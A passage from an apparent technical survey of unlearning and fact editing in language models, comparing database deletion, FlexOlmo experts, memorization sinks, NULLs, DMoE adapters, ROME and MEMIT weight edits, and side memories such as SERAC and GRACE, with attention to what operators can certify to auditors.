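The mismatch also shows that unlearning can mean either restoring the database to what it would have been without the entry or stopping the system from giving the answer. A database that never contained the entry for the capital of the United States, but did contain the one about the seat of government, would still return Washington for the same question. The Noise deletion leaves exactly that database, so it is perfect unlearning in the first sense but not in the second.

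The company can truthfully certify which entries it removed and when. It can also test Anna's fact in all three states, using several phrasings, and report that this version of the system did not reveal her employer in those tests. If the answer appears, the log of retrieved values should show whether another entry supplied it. This is far better evidence than a company could offer after deleting a document from an ordinary retrieval system.

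The company can't certify from these tests that the fact is absent from the weights, or that no other question would bring it out. The auditors tested single facts in English and left out questions that combine several facts. If Norvik has its own entry for "Oslo office, Staff → Anna", someone could still work out where she works.

An average leakage rate also can't replace a test of Anna's own fact. None of the 100 facts from the released database leaked with retrieval off. Even if those facts were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true leakage rate of up to about 3%, because at 3% a sample of 100 would contain no leaks about one time in 20. Anna's fact may also be riskier than average if she is well known, because the auditors observed that the few leaks seemed to concentrate on frequently mentioned names.

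### Deleting more, or storing each fact once

The auditors propose two repairs. One is a wider deletion that also removes every entry whose similarity to the target is above some limit. This might catch the entry about the seat of government, but it could also remove "United States, Largest City → New York City", which is true and which nobody asked to delete. A narrower rule would remove only similar entries with the same value. It would keep the New York City entry but miss "Norvik, Employee → Anna", where the value and the entity are swapped.

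The other proposal is to store each fact once, in a canonical record, and make every alias or paraphrase a pointer to it. Deleting the record would then disable all the pointers, and correcting it would update every wording. But it is hard to decide, when entries are added, which ones state the same fact. "Capital" and "seat of government" refer to the same city in the United States but not in the Netherlands, where the capital is Amsterdam and the government sits in The Hague. Merging the two relations everywhere would introduce errors, but keeping them separate would leave the American "seat of government" entry in place after the "capital" entry was deleted.

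Auditors can test either repair by running the same audit again. R should fall, but they would also need to ask about neighbouring facts, since deleting the whole database would also bring R to zero.

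## Components tied to the origin of the training data

Deleting a database entry removes only the fact recorded in it. If a newspaper withdraws its archive from a model, deleting entries is not enough, because the model has also learned phrases, habits of style and minor facts from the articles, and nobody has listed these. Some researchers therefore leave such knowledge in the weights but organise training by origin, so that an engineer can switch off whatever the model learned from one publisher, book series or article.

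An early system of this kind was DEMix, which Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) presented in *DEMix Layers*. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which several feed-forward networks, called experts, replace each feed-forward layer. DEMix has one expert for each of eight kinds of text, such as court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments, and each document trains only the expert that matches its label. An engineer can later remove the expert for court opinions, but those opinions also helped train the attention layers, which all the experts share. Gururangan and colleagues therefore describe this as "simulating" the removal of a kind of text.

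### An expert from each data owner

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) keep each owner's data out of the shared parts of the model. They first trained an ordinary model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of public web text. Each data owner copies this model's feed-forward layers and trains the copy on private data, while keeping the attention layers and the original feed-forward layers frozen. The owner then hands over the weights of the trained copy, called the owner's expert, without sharing the data.

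Every expert comes with a row of numbers, r, for the router, which chooses experts for each token at each layer. The row starts as an average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents, and training then adjusts it. The router scores an expert by multiplying its row with the token's hidden state x:

score = r · x

If x is (1, 2), a public expert with the row (1, 0.5) scores 2, a news expert with the row (0, 1.5) scores 3, and a mathematics expert with the row (1, 0) scores 1. Deleting the news row leaves the other scores at 2 and 1. In the full system, the four experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer outputs a weighted sum of their results.

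During training, each owner's expert competes for tokens only with the public expert, not with the other owners' experts. To compensate, Shi and colleagues add a negative constant to the new expert's score during its training, so the router selects it for fewer tokens and it specialises more narrowly.

In the experiments, the researchers acted as the data owners, using seven collections of text: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics and Reddit posts. They trained each expert on 50 billion tokens. The combined model, which includes the public expert, has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion of them for each token.

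### What exact removal requires

To withdraw the news archive, an engineer deletes the news expert and its router row. No one used the archive to compute the remaining weights, so they are the same as if the newspaper had never taken part. This removal is exact because of how the parts were trained, so confirming it requires no test of the model's answers. The engineer can also run the remaining model to see how it answers without having learned the material, a comparison that an ordinary model does not provide.

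Parts of a model that never train on the archive can still be influenced by it, so keeping the archive away from them is not quite enough to isolate its effect. Suppose a model's output is the sum of a general neuron and a memory neuron, and the memory neuron has learned from the archive to output 2. Another document calls for an output of 5. If both neurons are active while the model trains on that document, the general neuron learns to output 3. Deleting the memory neuron then leaves an output of 3, whereas a model trained without the archive would have learned to output 5.

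Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, call this co-adaptation. They proved for a simple two-layer network that deleting an isolated memory neuron does not produce the same model as training without the memorised example. They also found signs of co-adaptation in a small language model, which they trained so that repeated stories could change only one group of neurons and all other stories could change only the rest. Deleting the first group still made the model worse at predicting new stories, and the damage grew as training went on.

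FlexOlmo avoids co-adaptation because each owner trains their expert alongside only the public expert, which is frozen.

An optional step makes the removal of an owner's data inexact. After combining the experts, Shi and colleagues can tune all the router rows together on public text, which they select by training a classifier to find documents resembling each owner's private ones. The selection depends on the private data, so the tuned rows do too, including those that remain after an owner leaves. Repeating the tuning without that owner's selection would make the removal exact again. Skipping the step lowers the average score only slightly, from 52.4 to 51.3.

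Exact removal withdraws a collection of data, but the facts in it may also appear in other collections. If a public website repeated the newspaper's story, the public expert may still supply it. Removal also applies only to the whole archive, so to withdraw one article, the newspaper would have to retrain its expert, starting from the public model.

An expert's name also doesn't always identify the original source of its knowledge. For the Reddit collection, GPT-4o mini rewrote posts as multiple-choice questions and answers, so an error in the Reddit expert could come from a user's post or from the rewriting. The same uncertainty affects adapters trained on rewritten documents.

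### What the separate experts gain and lose

Shi and colleagues evaluated the eight-expert model on 31 tasks. In their smaller trial, the strongest earlier merging method was BTM (Branch-Train-Merge), which trains separate models and mixes their outputs.

| | Public model | BTM | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55.9 | 59.4 | 60.4 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 23.1 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 24.0 | 17.2 |
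| News writing | 76.0 | 73.6 | 80.7 |
| Average of all categories | 42.4 | 47.6 | 52.4 |

The reported average relative improvement over the public model is 41%, but the averages in the paper's table give only about 24%. About half of that gain comes from mathematics and programming, where the public model could do very little. The other headline figure, a 10.1% improvement over earlier merging methods, matches the table (52.4 against 47.6).

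FlexOlmo, which trains on each owner's data separately, averaged 47.8 in a trial with four collections, compared with 51.5 for a mixture-of-experts model trained jointly on all the data. But the joint model used about twice as much computation, and with equal computation it reached only 46.3. FlexOlmo also mixes its experts inside every layer instead of at the output, so each expert's share of a prediction can't be calculated exactly, as it can with kNN-LM and MemSFT.

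When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert in the opt-out test, the news-writing score fell and scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed. In the news task, the model continues an article from its first 32 tokens, and another language model grades the continuation for journalistic quality, coherence and fluency. This score measures style far more than knowledge of the articles' content. The test therefore helps show what users lose when a newspaper withdraws its data, but it can't show whether facts from the archive remain elsewhere in the model.

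Sharing an expert can also expose a little of its training data. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection, gave each model the first 32 tokens of each document, and sampled ten continuations. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The extraction rate was 1.6% for a separate model trained on the mathematics collection, 0.7% for FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert, and 0.1% for the public model, which was not trained on the documents. Some text is so predictable that a model can reproduce it without having been trained on it, so even a near-verbatim copy is not conclusive evidence of its source.

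This design is meant for data owners such as hospitals and public bodies. *Modular LLMs at scale* (July 2026), a blog post by Ai2, the institute behind FlexOlmo, describes how the Danish Foundation Models project adapted it. Danish institutions hold text they aren't allowed to share, and full-size experts for all of them would need more memory than their computers have. Researchers at the University of Southern Denmark and the company Ordbogen therefore replaced most of the experts with low-rank adapters. The best configuration of their version, FlexMoRE, outperformed a similar model with full-size experts and had less than a third of the weights. Knowledge tasks needed lower ranks than reasoning tasks. The post doesn't report a removal test for FlexMoRE, but the argument for exact removal doesn't depend on an expert's size.

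Ai2 also describes its newer project EMO, in which the experts' specialities emerge during training, so developers don't have to define the categories in advance. Each expert would then no longer correspond to a data owner, and removing an expert would remove a topic instead of one owner's data.

### Sinks for memorised text

Each expert in FlexOlmo adds more than 4 billion weights, so a separate expert for each source is practical for seven collections but not for the 6 million articles of Wikipedia, any of which someone might want removed. Separate experts also can't learn from one another's text. *Memorization Sinks* instead trains one model on all the text together but reserves part of the model for information peculiar to individual texts.

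In its main small experiment, 70% of the feed-forward neurons are active for every story. The other 30% form a pool of "sinks". Each story's identifier determines which sinks are active with it, so the same ones are active whenever the story is repeated. After training, the researchers switch off the whole pool.

No one specifies what the sinks should store. Patterns common to many stories strengthen in the shared neurons because every story reinforces them. The shared neurons retain the exact wording of one story less well, since updates from other stories keep overwriting it. The story's own sinks are active less often, so they preserve the wording better. Once they reproduce it, little of the story's loss remains to train the shared neurons on the same wording. Because any given sink is usually off, the shared neurons also learn not to depend on it, which limits co-adaptation.

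The training data contained 100 children's stories repeated 128 times each, along with 20,000 stories that appeared once. With the sinks off, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model, and better than a model that had never seen the repeated stories. An ordinary model had almost no loss on the repeated stories. With the sinks off, the loss on them rose to about 66% of the loss of a model that hadn't memorised them. So the shared neurons had learned something useful from the repeated stories but had also kept part of their wording.

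Ghosal and colleagues then trained models of up to 1.7 billion weights, mostly on general text. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. The method also needs reliable identifiers. It still worked when the identifiers were wrong in 10% of repetitions, but it isolated the stories much less well when they were wrong in half.

### A switch for each Wikipedia article

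Switching off the whole pool removes every memorised text at once. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) makes it possible to remove a single source. Its models, called NULLs, keep the sinks of one source active when they answer, and unlearning a source means never activating its sinks again.

A model of 1 billion weights was trained on Wikipedia, with each article treated as a source. Every layer has 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks. The article's title seeds a random number generator, which picks 100 of the sinks. Each sink is shared by about 75,000 of the 6 million articles, but two articles have on average only 1.25 sinks in common per layer, so the combination of sinks identifies the article.

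To measure what the model knew, Ghosal and colleagues used fill-in-the-blank questions and calculated a truth ratio:

truth ratio = probability of the correct answer / average probability of plausible wrong answers

A model counts as knowing a fact if the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the average probability of the wrong answers is above 1. For example, if the correct answer has a probability of 0.3 and the wrong ones average 0.1, the ratio is 3. The probabilities are adjusted for the length of the answers. The experiment compared three conditions: the article's own sinks active, the sinks of the most similar other article active instead, and a model retrained without the article.

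Turning off the target article's sinks had almost no effect on facts found in several articles. For most facts found only in the target article, the ratio fell towards zero. The model retained some others, but the retrained model could also answer questions about them, so they could evidently be inferred from other text. On average, the model with the article's sinks off closely matched the retrained one. Two methods that unlearn by further training, gradient ascent and NPO, damaged knowledge of facts in similar articles about as fast as they removed the target.

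A second experiment treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source among 5,000 clusters of web pages. With the books' sinks off, the model matched one trained on the web pages alone, both in its loss on the books and in its resistance to prompts that a search algorithm had optimised to extract passages. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on part of the books to measure how quickly they relearned the rest. After NPO, the model recovered the knowledge within 10 training steps, whereas the model with its sinks off relearned at about the same pace as one never trained on the books.

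The sinks do not seem to have reduced general ability. The model with sinks averaged 56.0% accuracy on four benchmarks, and an ordinary model of the same size averaged 55.5%. But both models are weak. On Winogrande, where each question has two options, they scored 53% and 51%, close to chance, so that benchmark could hardly have shown a loss.

### Exact removal and tested removal

The shared neurons of NULLs are trained on every article, including any that are later removed. Nothing in the training procedure guarantees that these neurons hold no information from a given article, and tests showed slight traces. When the pool of sinks was smaller, so that articles shared more of them, the gap between the model with its sinks off and the retrained model widened a little.

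| | Unit of removal | Did the remaining weights train on the data? | Grounds for trusting the removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEMix | One of eight kinds of text | Yes, in the attention layers | Tests |
| FlexOlmo, no router tuning | One owner's collection | No | The training procedure |
| FlexOlmo, router tuning | One owner's collection | No, but the data influenced the tuning | Tests, or repeated tuning |
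| Memorization Sinks | All memorised text | Yes | Tests |
| NULLs | One article or cluster | Yes | Comparison with retraining |

The two kinds of removal need different audits. For FlexOlmo without router tuning, an auditor can check the training records and compare fingerprints of the remaining files with the originals, without querying the model. For NULLs, the best evidence is a comparison with a retrained model. Researchers can retrain a small model for a few removals, but a company that receives a real request won't have a retrained model to compare against. It would have to assume that its own model behaves like the tested ones, and Ghosal and colleagues tested none larger than 1 billion weights.

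Switching off sinks also leaves the article's information in the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights and the mask generator can enter the article's title and turn the sinks back on, which is far easier than the attacks in the Harry Potter experiment. A company can prevent this if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it publishes the weights.

Ghosal and colleagues mention a permanent alternative, setting the source's sinks to zero, but don't test it. It would not work for long with the Wikipedia settings. Each removal would zero 1.25% of the pool, and after about 55 removals half of it would be gone, along with about half of every other article's sinks.

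Unlike FlexOlmo, NULLs can remove one article while the model keeps what it learned from all the articles together. That makes it the better choice for someone who needs fine control and can accept good test results in place of a guarantee. Both systems require the unit of removal to be fixed before training, so NULLs has no separate sinks for a person mentioned in 40 articles.

The sinks might also help with attribution, since an engineer can compare the model's answers with an article's sinks turned on and off. Ghosal and colleagues leave testing the reliability of this method to future work. Like other such comparisons, it would have trouble when several sources contain the same information. Their set-up also replaces the sinks that are turned off with those of a similar article, so the comparison is between two articles rather than between one article and none.

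### Is a router's choice evidence of source use?

A router's log records which experts were active when a model such as FlexOlmo wrote an answer, but an active news expert may not mean that the answer came from the news archive. The best evidence on this question comes from a system with much smaller experts.

Yue, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Mixture-of-Experts for Parametric Knowledge Injection*, trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of 27,613 Wikipedia passages of about 100 words. They followed the Parametric RAG recipe but attached each adapter only to the last feed-forward layer. An adapter takes about 10 seconds to train and 481 kibibytes to store. Each adapter is trained separately, without the other passages, so deleting it and its passage's entry in the search index removes that paragraph-length passage exactly.

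The system, DMoE, consults its experts only when the model seems unsure of the next token. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

entropy = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. With natural logarithms, a model that divides its probability evenly among eight tokens has an entropy of 2.08, and one that gives 0.9 to one token and 0.1 to another has an entropy of 0.33. When the entropy exceeds 2.0, the system uses the BM25 search formula to compare the text so far with the passages, and adds the adapters of the three best-matching passages to the model. These adapters stay active until the entropy next exceeds 2.0.

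On four sets of 300 questions, with two models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights, DMoE had the best or joint best result on 11 of 14 scores. Yue and colleagues also varied the router. These results match those of the smaller model on HotpotQA:

| | Exact answers | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain tokens, BM25 chooses | 18.0% | 25.5 |
| Uncertain tokens, random experts | 17.7% | 24.1 |
| Random moments, BM25 chooses | 16.7% | 24.6 |
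| Every token, BM25 chooses | 12.0% | 16.7 |

Yue and colleagues conclude that it matters both when the system activates experts and which ones it chooses. The evidence that the choice of experts matters is weak. Using random experts, nearly all of them trained on irrelevant passages, lowered exact match from 18.0% to 17.7% and F1 by 1.5 points. If these figures come from the usual 300 questions, the drop in exact match is a single answer, from 54 correct to 53.

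In another test they kept only a hundredth of the experts, or about 276. Most of the relevant passages must have been missing, yet the score on HotpotQA again fell by a single answer, and the score on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose from 56.7% to 57.7%. The most likely explanation is that the adapters all help the model answer in the right form, as the document adapters of Parametric RAG appear to, and that this accounts for most of whatever benefit they provide. A run with no experts would show how large that benefit is, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

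So a DMoE log could list the passage about Norvik beside a correct answer that the model would also have given with three random passages instead. Like a log of retrieved documents, it is not evidence that the model used the passages it lists.

The trigger is no better as a sign that the model lacks a fact. Entropy is high wherever many continuations are possible, including at the start of a sentence that could be worded in several ways, and low when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose Norvik moves from Oslo to Bergen and an engineer trains a new expert on the announcement. If the base model still gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.95, the system doesn't consult the new expert at that token, so the update has no effect unless an earlier uncertain token activated the expert.

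Yue and colleagues defend the trigger by showing that DMoE answered 41.7% of questions correctly where the base model was most certain and 13.3% where it was least certain. This shows that the questions the base model was less certain about are harder, but not that the experts supplied the missing knowledge, since the system did worst on the questions where it should have needed them most.

FlexOlmo's router tends to activate experts that match the topic, such as the mathematics expert for mathematical text. But it selects four of eight experts for every token at every layer, in combinations that differ between layers, so almost any long answer will involve most of them. Each of the router's rows also begins as an average of one owner's documents, so its score measures how closely the text resembles those documents. A question about the capital of France, worded like a headline, could activate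 the news expert even though the fact is stored in the public expert.

The log is more useful for ruling sources out. If DMoE never loaded the Norvik expert, that expert had no part in the answer. If DMoE did load it, the log isn't enough, but the engineer can replace it with an expert trained on an unrelated passage and generate the answer again, as with the adapters of Parametric RAG. This comparison is unusually clean because DMoE's experts act after the last attention layer. They leave nothing in the key-value cache, so an expert can affect later tokens only through the words it helped to choose. If "Oslo" still appears in the answer after the swap, the passage wasn't needed for it, even if the router chose its expert.

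## Changing one fact at a time: weight edits and side memories

A language model trained before May 2025 will probably complete "The chancellor of Germany is" with "Olaf Scholz", although Friedrich Merz has since taken office. If a model looks facts up in a database, someone can change the entry, but an ordinary model has no such entry. Its operator can either edit the weights until the model produces "Friedrich Merz", or leave them alone and store the correction in a side memory, which overrides the model when a question is relevant.

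### Rewriting a fact in the weights

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method of editing weights. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-weight model, recalls a fact. They ran prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, then added noise to the subject's name so that the model tended to fail to give the right answer. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one hidden state to its normal value. Over 1,000 statements, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward layers contributed most of the effect at that token.

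ROME treats one feed-forward matrix W in this region as a lookup table. The matrix receives a key k, a list of numbers that represents the subject (here Germany), and outputs a value that carries information about the subject to later layers. The method searches for a value v that makes the model write "Friedrich Merz", then changes W so that k produces v. In simplified form, the edited matrix is

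W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The bracket is the gap between the output the editor wants and the one W gives now. Suppose W is the identity matrix, which leaves every list unchanged, the key is (1, 1) and the new value is (2, 0):

```
W = | 1   0 |    update = |  0.5   0.5 |    W′ = |  1.5   0.5 |
    | 0   1 |             | -0.5  -0.5 |         | -0.5   0.5 |
```

W′ turns (1, 1) into (2, 0), as intended. But it also changes the output for (1, 0) from (1, 0) to (1.5, −0.5), because that key overlaps with (1, 1). Only keys at right angles to (1, 1), such as (1, −1), keep their old outputs exactly.

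The full formula reduces this damage by using statistics from Wikipedia text to make the change smaller along directions that ordinary text uses heavily. If text used the first direction three times as heavily as the second, (1, 0) would move half as far, to (1.25, −0.25), but (0, 1) would move further than before.

The key also represents Germany as a whole rather than its chancellor, so the model uses the new value when answering other questions about Germany. Meng and colleagues penalise values that change what the model predicts after "Germany is a". This protects the model's general idea of the country but doesn't check each fact about it.

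"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tests ROME by writing false statements into GPT-2 XL. Before editing, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of cases. After editing, it did so in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% with reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the true answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing. Each edit works in only one direction, so an edit that changes the answer to "The chancellor of Germany is" must be followed by another for "The office held by Friedrich Merz is".

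### Many edits to one model

Suppose the operator notices the damage to (1, 0) in the example and edits the weights so that this key gives (1, 0) again. The formula restores that output exactly, but (1, 1) now gives (1.5, 0.5), so the second edit undoes half of the first. Solving for both keys at once avoids the problem, since the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) gives the intended output for both.

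MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed from ROME, solves for thousands of facts together. If the columns of K are the new keys and R holds the gaps for all of them, the update to one layer is

Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ summarises the keys already in use. It includes a setting λ that, as *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains, controls how strongly the method protects old associations against new ones. With C₀ equal to the identity, the edit in the example would be a compromise between old and new, moving the output for (1, 1) to about (1.67, 0.33) instead of (2, 0). MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights.

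These are the results for GPT-J after 10,000 false facts, as percentages of test prompts:

| | New answer preferred | Same, reworded prompt | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT, all at once | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

All three of ROME's scores are about what a coin toss would give, so the edits had left the model unable to tell the answers apart. ROME's results began to decline at 32 edits.

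News arrives one item at a time, however, and MEMIT does worse when facts are edited that way. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time, and answers about similar subjects got steadily worse as the edits accumulated. ROME lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT did, but with both methods gradual forgetting was eventually followed by a sudden collapse.

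A single ROME edit can cause a model to collapse. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found extreme cases where perplexity exceeded one million. On average, ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5. Setting a tenth of the edited layer's weights to zero lowered the average to 25.7 and brought the collapsed models close to normal. But this repair usually reversed the edit, so it doesn't help an operator who wants to keep the new fact.

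### The old answer under the new one

Holmov and colleagues trained one mask, a list of weights to set to zero, on 3,000 different edits, then applied it to edits outside the training set. With ROME and MEMIT on three models, the model again preferred the original answer for 68% to 82% of these edits. The mask couldn't have supplied those answers, so they must have survived somewhere in the model.

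They attribute this to the edit making the layer's output so strong that later attention layers attend mostly to it and too little to the original fact. In GPT-2 XL, ROME gave new answers an average probability of 0.87, whereas the unedited model gave the true answers only 0.045. This may also be why edits fail to reach related facts. The experiment doesn't show that the edited layer itself still holds the old answer, because other layers may supply it. The difference hardly matters to anyone who needs a fact deleted, because the old answer, "Olaf Scholz", is still in the weights.

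The strength of an edit also makes it detectable. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models to name the new answer from the edited matrix, without the question or the original matrix. For ROME edits, accuracy ranged from 91% to 99% across four models. They also reversed edits by splitting the matrix into rank-one pieces and discarding the largest, where the edit tends to dominate. This restored the original next word in up to 94% of cases on GPT-2 XL, but only about 80% on Llama 3 and 63% on Qwen2.5. The main tests used one edit per matrix. An operator with hundreds of edits would usually want to withdraw one and keep the others, which is the aim of *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026).

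Saving a copy of every update doesn't fully solve this. In the example with two edits, subtracting the first update from the final matrix leaves (1, 0) with the output (0.5, 0.5), which matches neither the original output nor the one the second edit was meant to produce. This happens because the second update was calculated with the first already in place. To withdraw one edit safely, the operator has to return to the original weights and redo all the others.

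### Corrections stored as text

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) presents SERAC, which stores each correction as a line of text, such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". When a question arrives, a small network called the scope classifier estimates the probability that each stored line applies to it. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a separate small model reads the question and the line with that probability, then writes the answer. Otherwise the base model answers as usual.

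The operator can therefore read every edit in the list, test one alone by removing the others, and withdraw it by deleting it. The order in which she added the edits doesn't matter. A log of the classifier's choices also records which model wrote each answer, but it doesn't record whether that model used the edit, just as a log of retrieved documents doesn't record whether the model used them.

Mitchell and colleagues tested ten edits at a time on a set that included indirect questions, such as "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" SERAC answered 91.3% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 51.5% for the next best method. SERAC also changed 2.8% of the answers that it should have left alone.

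Testing the parts separately also showed which one caused most of the errors. The classifier recognised 98.5% of simple paraphrases but only 85.5% of the harder questions. Given the right line, the small model answered 98.7% of those harder questions correctly. Most failures therefore occurred because the classifier missed that an edit applied, which left the base model to answer from its old weights. The classifier can also apply an edit where it shouldn't, for example to "Who was chancellor of Germany in 2023?", where the right answer is still Scholz. In a fact-checking test, it wrongly applied an edit to about 29% of closely related claims.

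SERAC retrieves only one stored edit per question, so it is likely to fail on questions that depend on two. The small model must also rely on its own weights for any information the edit doesn't contain. Mitchell and colleagues tested up to 75 edits at once, and performance barely declined.

### Corrections stored as hidden states

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) describes a side memory designed for thousands of edits. GRACE attaches a codebook to one layer of the model. Each entry in the codebook has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the hidden state that the edited question produced just before that layer, and the value is a list of numbers trained to produce the right answer. If a new question's hidden state lies within the radius of the nearest key, the value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise, the layer works as before.

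They made 1,392 edits in a row to GPT-2 XL, correcting false sentences in biographies. Lower perplexity is better in both columns:

| | Ordinary text | Corrected sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 15.98 | 132.7 |
| ROME | 30.28 | 103.82 |
| GRACE | 15.84 | 7.14 |

The comparison puts ROME at a disadvantage because its designers built it to change one short fact at a time. Still, GRACE did not impair the model's handling of ordinary text.

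The radius determines which paraphrases an edit covers. With a small radius, "Who leads the German government?" may fall outside the entry for "Who is the chancellor of Germany?" and get the old answer. A large one covers more wordings but also applies the edit to unrelated questions. Whatever the radius, the edit doesn't update other facts that follow from it, a limitation Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge. If someone updates the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID, the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic stays the same. Likewise, after the edit about Merz, the model may still name Angela Merkel as the previous chancellor, when the answer should now be Scholz.

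Hartvigsen and colleagues point out that an operator can detach the codebook, inspect it and undo edits without affecting the base model. But an entry doesn't always correspond to one edit. When a new edit is close to an entry with the same answer, GRACE widens that entry's radius instead of adding another. In one experiment, 1,000 edits produced only 137 entries. If corrections about Merz as chancellor and Merz as party leader share an entry, deleting it withdraws both. When nearby edits have different answers, GRACE shrinks the older entry's radius so that the two don't overlap, and deleting the newer entry doesn't restore the original radius. The operator therefore needs a log of every edit and every change of radius, as well as the codebook.

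WISE, from 2024, keeps less of this separation. It stores edits in a second copy of one feed-forward matrix, training batches of edits on partly separate groups of the copy's weights and then merging the groups. For each question, the system chooses between the original matrix and the copy. An operator can switch off the whole copy, but removing a single edit from it is as hard as removing one adapter from a merged set.

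### Learning facts in the weights one after another

An operator can also train the model on each new fact as it arrives. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (July 2026), O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues tested how long such facts last. They taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts in sequence, including "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C." For each fact, they trained a new LoRA adapter and merged it into the weights before moving to the next. They trained some models on the same sentence in two formats for each fact, and others on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences.

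The experimenters then asked new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. After the twentieth fact, the models trained on repeated sentences correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen, while those trained on varied examples correctly answered 46%. On a second set of facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%. Distillation, in which the model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has the fact in its prompt, scored between 13% and 31%.

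A further experiment varied the training of one original fact and of ten facts that came after it. The figures are the percentage of questions about the original fact that the model still answered correctly:

| | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Original fact repeated | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Original fact varied | 7.8 | 44.2 |

Whether the model retained the original fact depended on how it learned later facts, while how it learned the original made no clear difference. A test on the day of an update is therefore weak evidence of whether the update will still work a month and ten updates later.

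O'Neill and colleagues also tried leaving the adapters unmerged and pushing each one to respond to different directions from the earlier ones. This scored 46.7% on questions that required using the facts, compared with 44.4% without the push and 45.6% with ordinary merging. All the adapters stayed active at once, so storing them separately gave no protection.

Many of the lost facts left a trace in the model. When a model trained on repeated sentences could no longer use a fact at all, the original sentence typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained from training. Of the wrong answers about these facts, 68.8% contained material from a later fact. The model also lost general ability. Even when it was trained on varied examples, its score on 100 unrelated test items fell from 81.0% to 62.3%.

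So the answer to the question in the title is "only partly", at least for these methods and a model of this size. The facts mostly contradicted the model's existing knowledge, which may make them harder to retain. Repeated sentences also changed the weights more than varied examples did, so the size of the updates may explain some of the difference. O'Neill and colleagues didn't test ROME or MEMIT.

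Their results also support learning in weights. Immediately after training on varied examples, the model could use a fact in new situations almost as reliably as it could state it, which GRACE's isolated corrections don't allow. Two papers from May 2026 propose ways to reduce the forgetting. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026), the model selects up to ten layers to update for each new passage. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) describes prompting the original model to write out old knowledge, then training on that text alongside the new. Both papers appeared before the July study, but either method could be tested on the same twenty facts. It would have to compete with putting the facts in the prompt. When O'Neill and colleagues did this for each fact with the fully updated model, it correctly answered 77.4% of the questions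 that required using the facts.

### What an operator can put on record

Zhang and colleagues recommend trying external memory first when knowledge changes, and providing a way to reverse every update and a certificate for auditors. The certificate for an update about the new chancellor would have to record what changed, when, and which answers it affects.

SERAC stores each edit as a statement of what changed, so the operator only has to add a date. A weight edit needs a separate record, and nothing in the matrix guarantees that the record is complete. An auditor can check it by redoing the listed edits on an archived copy of the original weights and comparing the result with the model in use. Without that archive, the auditor has to rely on methods like those of Youssef and colleagues, which recover the name "Friedrich Merz" more easily than the date of the edit or the reason for it.

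The routes differ most in which answers an edit affects. Before switching on the line about Merz, a SERAC operator can run the classifier over last month's questions and list every one the line would have applied to. The rest will go to the same model as before. GRACE allows the same check using distances. A ROME edit slightly shifts the output for almost every key. The operator can therefore only compare the old and new models' answers on a set of questions, which may miss a change.

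Even SERAC's list covers only the questions that the edit affects, and it can omit some that the edit should affect. The question about the previous chancellor may be missing, and none of these systems would warn the operator. She has to think of such consequences herself and add a correction for each.
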